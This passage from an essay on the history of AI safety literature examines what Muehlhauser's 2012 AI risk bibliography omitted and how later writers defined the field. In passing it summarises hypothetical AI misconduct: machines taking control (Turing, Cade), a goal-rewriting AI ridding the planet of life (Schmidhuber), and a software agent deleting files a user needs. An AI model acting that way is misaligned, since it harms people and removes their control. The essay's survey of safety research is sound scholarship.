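Paper counts are even harder to compare. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports 954 safety papers for 2026, up from nine in 2019. A known safety organization or funder was behind 150 of the 954, or about 16 percent, compared with five of the nine in 2019. Most of the growth now comes from researchers outside the organizations set up to work on AI safety. In 2012, by contrast, one small nonprofit was involved in at least a quarter of Muehlhauser's list, and nothing on it came from machine learning conferences.

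A broader definition gives a far larger number. *AI safety*, a data page from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), counts 11,829 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one American author. It puts those at 21 percent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles, or more than 9,000 a year. Yet ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which used data up to 2023, found that safety remained a tiny part of AI research.

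Muehlhauser wanted extended discussions of how AI could end civilization, which neither total measures. A paper on making an image classifier more reliable would not have qualified, though it might well count as AI safety today. Many current papers test or repair existing systems and need not discuss human extinction. Nobody seems to have applied his rule to the literature of 2026. Doing so would shrink the modern totals, perhaps drastically, but would require reading thousands of papers.

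## What did the list leave out, and why does that matter?

Muehlhauser's rule explains some of the gaps in his list but not others. A good place to tell them apart is the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which gave much of two issues in 2012 to commentaries on Chalmers's paper about the singularity. As guest editor, Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, described how he had sought responses from philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers and others. There were 26 in all, and five of them are on Muehlhauser's final list. The journal chose the 26, not the Institute, so they make a fair sample for testing his selection. Chalmers sorted them by main subject in his reply:

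| Main subject | Commentaries | On Muehlhauser's list |
|---|---|---|
| How people should handle a singularity | 3 | 3 |
| Whether a singularity, or AI at all, will happen | 12 | 2 |
| What a singularity would be like | 3 | 0 |
| Consciousness, personal identity or links to other fields | 8 | 0 |

Papers on how to handle a singularity belong on the list because they discuss solutions, and papers on consciousness plainly don't belong. In the first issue, which held 13 of the commentaries, Susan Blackmore and Barry Dainton wrote about whether a person would survive being copied into a computer, and Damien Broderick wrote about science fiction. Daniel Dennett mostly set the singularity aside to dispute Chalmers's theory of consciousness. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, thought people might enter an intelligence explosion without noticing, while outsiders might mistake its highly compressed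 signals for random noise.

It's harder to explain why Muehlhauser listed only two of the 12 papers on whether a singularity will happen. These papers bear on how likely the danger is, because a machine can't end civilization if nobody can build it. He may have thought of the likelihood of AI and the likelihood of AI risk as different subjects. In his timeline of early ideas, he left out arguments that concerned only whether AI was possible or when it would arrive. That distinction would explain why Susan Greenfield's paper is missing, since she argued that the brain isn't a computer. But it would also exclude Heylighen's paper on intelligence and the body, which Muehlhauser added after the draft.

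The omission of Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, is the hardest to justify. Chalmers counted seven outright sceptics among the commentators and thought only three, including McDermott, had engaged with his argument in detail. Heylighen was one of the other four. McDermott objected that each improvement can be smaller than the last, so that the total approaches a limit, and that no method of building AI can be extended forever. Chalmers replied that his definitions already require each generation to improve on the last by at least a fixed amount, and that getting from human-level AI to something better takes only a small extension of the method. This answers McDermott on the logic, but it doesn't show that real improvements would stay that large. Muehlhauser knew McDermott's paper, because he had co-written a short rebuttal of its argument from computational complexity. McDermott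 accepted the rebuttal.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI researcher, wrote about machines that can rewrite their own goals. According to Awret's summary, such a machine might decide to rid the planet of sentient biological life, and constraining its values would make it much less capable. His paper ought to qualify for the list, unless only a small part of it was about the danger.

Chalmers counted 15 of the commentaries as sympathetic to the idea of a singularity and 10 as sceptical to some degree. Muehlhauser listed three sympathetic ones and two sceptical ones, a fifth of each group, so he doesn't seem to have been keeping sceptics out.

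He also missed a paper by Bostrom and the Institute's own Carl Shulman on whether the evolution of human intelligence is good evidence that engineers can produce it too. People can only ask this on a planet where intelligence evolved, so its evolution here might have been extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom argued that it probably wasn't, partly because intelligence also evolved separately in animals such as octopuses. The list includes nothing from the journal's second issue, where their paper appeared, so Muehlhauser may never have gone back to the journal after the spring.

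McDermott and Dennett also complained that the singularity distracts people from more important subjects. McDermott had in mind environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, and Dennett had in mind people's dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered that even a 1 percent chance of a singularity in the next century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it. Muehlhauser's list has 56 authors, some of whom had died, so by that standard the subject still had too few people.

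### Critics of the Institute

Joshua Fox's 2010 list gives some support to the suspicion that Muehlhauser favoured his own side. Muehlhauser left out nine of its 22 items, including all three that attacked the Institute's ideas. One was "Friendly AI is bunk" (2006), by Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010. The others were Hibbard's critiques of the Institute's guidelines on Friendly AI (2003) and of Yudkowsky's plan for extrapolating what humanity wants (2005). If Muehlhauser had left out nine items at random, the chance of omitting all three would have been about one in 18.

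The other six, though, include works that the Institute had good reason to keep, such as its own 2010 overview of long-term AI risk and a 2007 talk by Yudkowsky. Legg's page may have been unavailable, since a reader of Fox's post had already reported a broken link. Hibbard's critiques concern a proposed solution, and the rule does not exclude them. But the *AI risk bibliography draft* includes three other works by Hibbard, as well as a 2008 conference paper by Thomas Blake, Bernd Carsten Stahl and N. B. Fairweather subtitled "Why 'Friendly AI' won't work".

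The list also leaves out "Thinkism" (2008), a blog post by the writer Kevin Kelly. In its December 2012 newsletter, the Singularity Institute called it "one of the most substantive critiques" of a fast AI takeoff by a prominent intellectual. Kelly argued that thinking faster doesn't speed up research proportionately, because some experiments have to wait for slow processes. Research on extending healthy human life, for example, has to wait for cells to age. Michael Anissimov, the Institute's media director, replied that a superhuman intelligence could divide problems up, run many experiments at once and need fewer of them because it had better insight. That would shorten the wait without removing it, so the real disagreement is over how much shorter it would be. Kelly was writing more about speed than danger, so Muehlhauser could fairly have left him out.

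It is harder to defend leaving out Holden Karnofsky's "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", posted on LessWrong in May 2012. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that an AGI built to maximize even a carefully designed utility function would be extremely dangerous. He thought the Institute had neglected an alternative, "tool AI", which would work out answers and show them to people without acting on them. The post was long and covered both the danger and a possible solution. It came too late for the April version of the list, but Muehlhauser later added other work from 2012. The Institute knew about the idea by December, when it had an article on tool AI in the LessWrong wiki.

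### A prizewinner and some early warnings

Hibbard's prizewinning paper, "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors", isn't on the list either. It proposes building a powerful AI in two stages. An agent would first learn a model of the world without pursuing aims that could lead it astray. A second agent would then use the model to work out what people value and act on that. The paper meets the rule for inclusion because it is an extended analysis of a possible solution.

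The Institute had no reason to hide a paper it had just rewarded and announced to its supporters. Most likely, Muehlhauser stopped adding entries before the conference that December, and somebody reissued the file in May 2013 for another reason. If so, the "2012" in the title is more accurate than the file's date suggests.

The Institute named the prize after Alan Turing because he had recognized early how important machine intelligence would be. Its newsletter quoted his prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. He made it in a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". Muehlhauser had quoted the same passage in his timeline, but the talk is on neither the draft nor the final list. Although Turing's warning was brief, Muehlhauser made exceptions for early sources, such as Butler's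 newspaper article.

Cade, another author in the timeline, wrote at greater length in 1966 about a race between nations to build superhuman machines. Cade argued that a government that restricted what its machine knew would get worse advice, while one that told it everything would in effect hand it control of the country. Nations that refused to do so would fall behind those that did, and the whole world would end up under a single dictatorship. The list includes Shulman's 2009 paper on arms races but omits Cade's earlier account.

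Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, doesn't appear in the timeline either, so Muehlhauser may not have come across his 1960 *Science* article "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation". Wiener warned that if people can't interfere effectively with a machine once it is running, they need to be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want. Yudkowsky would make a similar argument about values more than 40 years later.

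These gaps distort the early history more than a missing 2012 paper distorts the later history, because the list has so few early entries. Good wrote four of the first six. Someone who knew the history only from the list would think he was almost alone in worrying about superhuman machines, but Turing had worried about them before him, and Wiener had raised the problem of such machines' goals in one of the world's leading journals.

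### Research on LessWrong

By December 2012 Muehlhauser and his staff had catalogued more than 50 pieces of original research on LessWrong, according to the Singularity Institute's newsletter. His bibliography includes one LessWrong post, which he wrote.

The rule accounts for most of this. The newsletter's examples are mainly about decision theory, logic and the theory of knowledge. Wei Dai had devised a new decision theory. Benja Fallenstein was working on logical uncertainty, the problem of how confident to be in a mathematical statement that nobody has proved or disproved. Vladimir Nesov had posed a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, in which a perfectly reliable predictor tosses a coin, gets tails and asks you for $100. It would have given you $10,000 on heads, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. Paying gains you nothing now, but people disposed to pay do better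 on average. The puzzle matters to anyone designing an agent that plans ahead, but it isn't an analysis of AI risk.

By the same standard, Muehlhauser's own post hardly qualifies. "The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)" is about evidence from neuroscience that the brain has three systems for valuing choices, which can conflict. Muehlhauser suggested that people might reject two of them on reflection, leaving the third as a starting point for working out what an AI should value. If that connection to AI risk is close enough for the list, some of the decision theory belongs there too.

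By 2015, a subject left out of the 2012 list had become part of the Institute's main research program. That year MIRI published Nate Soares's annotated bibliography on aligning superintelligence with human interests, which treats decision theory and logical uncertainty as central problems. MIRI also published a technical report on logical uncertainty by Soares and Fallenstein.

### What the rule itself shut out

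Muehlhauser overlooked perhaps a few dozen works. His selection rule excluded far more, including most of machine ethics and everything on the safety of ordinary software and robots.

"The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)", which Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni presented at a leading AI conference in 1994, is an example. They were worried about software agents that carry out instructions on a user's computer. An agent told to free up disk space might delete files the user needs. Weld and Etzioni gave their planning program two kinds of constraint. One prohibited it from disturbing certain conditions at all, and the other let it disturb a condition as long as it restored that condition afterwards. The paper doesn't qualify for the list because deleted files don't threaten civilization, but it addresses the same basic problem that concerned Yudkowsky and Bostrom, which is that a machine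 can do what it was told and ruin something nobody thought to mention.

Mainstream AI researchers had written very little about human extinction, but some had worked on harmful side effects, and engineers had decades of experience with software that injured people. The bibliography leaves out both, which gives a newcomer who relies on it the impression that mainstream AI researchers had written almost nothing useful about the problem.

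The list reflects one organization's view most clearly in what it left out. The individual omissions look careless, since Muehlhauser missed work by colleagues, critics, a prizewinner and the man the prize was named for. He asked readers to tell him what he had missed, but he asked on LessWrong, where many readers shared the Institute's idea of the subject. They were much more likely to notice a missing paper on superintelligence than to ask why the list had nothing on industrial robots.

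### Where later authors drew the line

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy set a broader scope in "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk", which MIRI released in 2013 and the journal *Physica Scripta* published in 2015. They counted serious damage to human well-being on a global scale as catastrophic, even if civilization survived. Their survey has more than 250 references, nearly three times the number of entries in Muehlhauser's list, although a survey also cites background works. They grouped the proposals into actions society could take, external constraints on an AGI, and internal designs that would make an AGI safe. This lets readers compare rival solutions directly, which is difficult in a list arranged by year.

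AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, split the literature by conclusion into its *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI* (2022) and a companion list of sources arguing against it. This makes disagreement easy to find, but it forces works onto one side or the other. AI Impacts stretched its own rules, as Muehlhauser had in his draft ten years earlier, by including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) in the list in favour. That paper is mostly about accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and their colleagues thought people could discuss productively without bringing in extreme scenarios.

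The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge tried to depend less on what its own researchers happened to know. Its *All publications* combines a hand-curated bibliography with papers that a machine learning model predicted to be relevant. A model can find authors whom nobody at the centre has heard of, which Muehlhauser's method could not easily do. But people still have to decide what counts as relevant before they can train the model or check its choices.

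Researchers now disagree about what counts as AI safety. In "AI Safety for Everyone" (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed mainly peer-reviewed research and found a great deal of work on the practical problems of current systems. They argued that tying safety to existential risk can put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and can turn people who doubt that risk against safety measures in general.

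Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini proposed defining AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation, in "What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?", published in *Philosophical Studies* the same year. They were recommending this definition and acknowledged that many safety researchers use a narrower one. Weld and Etzioni's paper would count under their definition.

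A broad label is also easier to abuse. Richard Ren and colleagues found in "Safetywashing" (2024) that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a company can present ordinary progress as progress on safety. They wanted to limit the label to goals that researchers can measure separately from general ability. This supports a stricter definition but not Muehlhauser's rule, since work on a small present-day problem could pass their test.

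Muehlhauser's question needs a narrow category, because a count that includes privacy research doesn't measure how many people are working on the possibility that AI will end civilization. But a compiler can keep the other entries and mark the ones that address that possibility, much as Chalmers sorted his 26 commentaries by subject.
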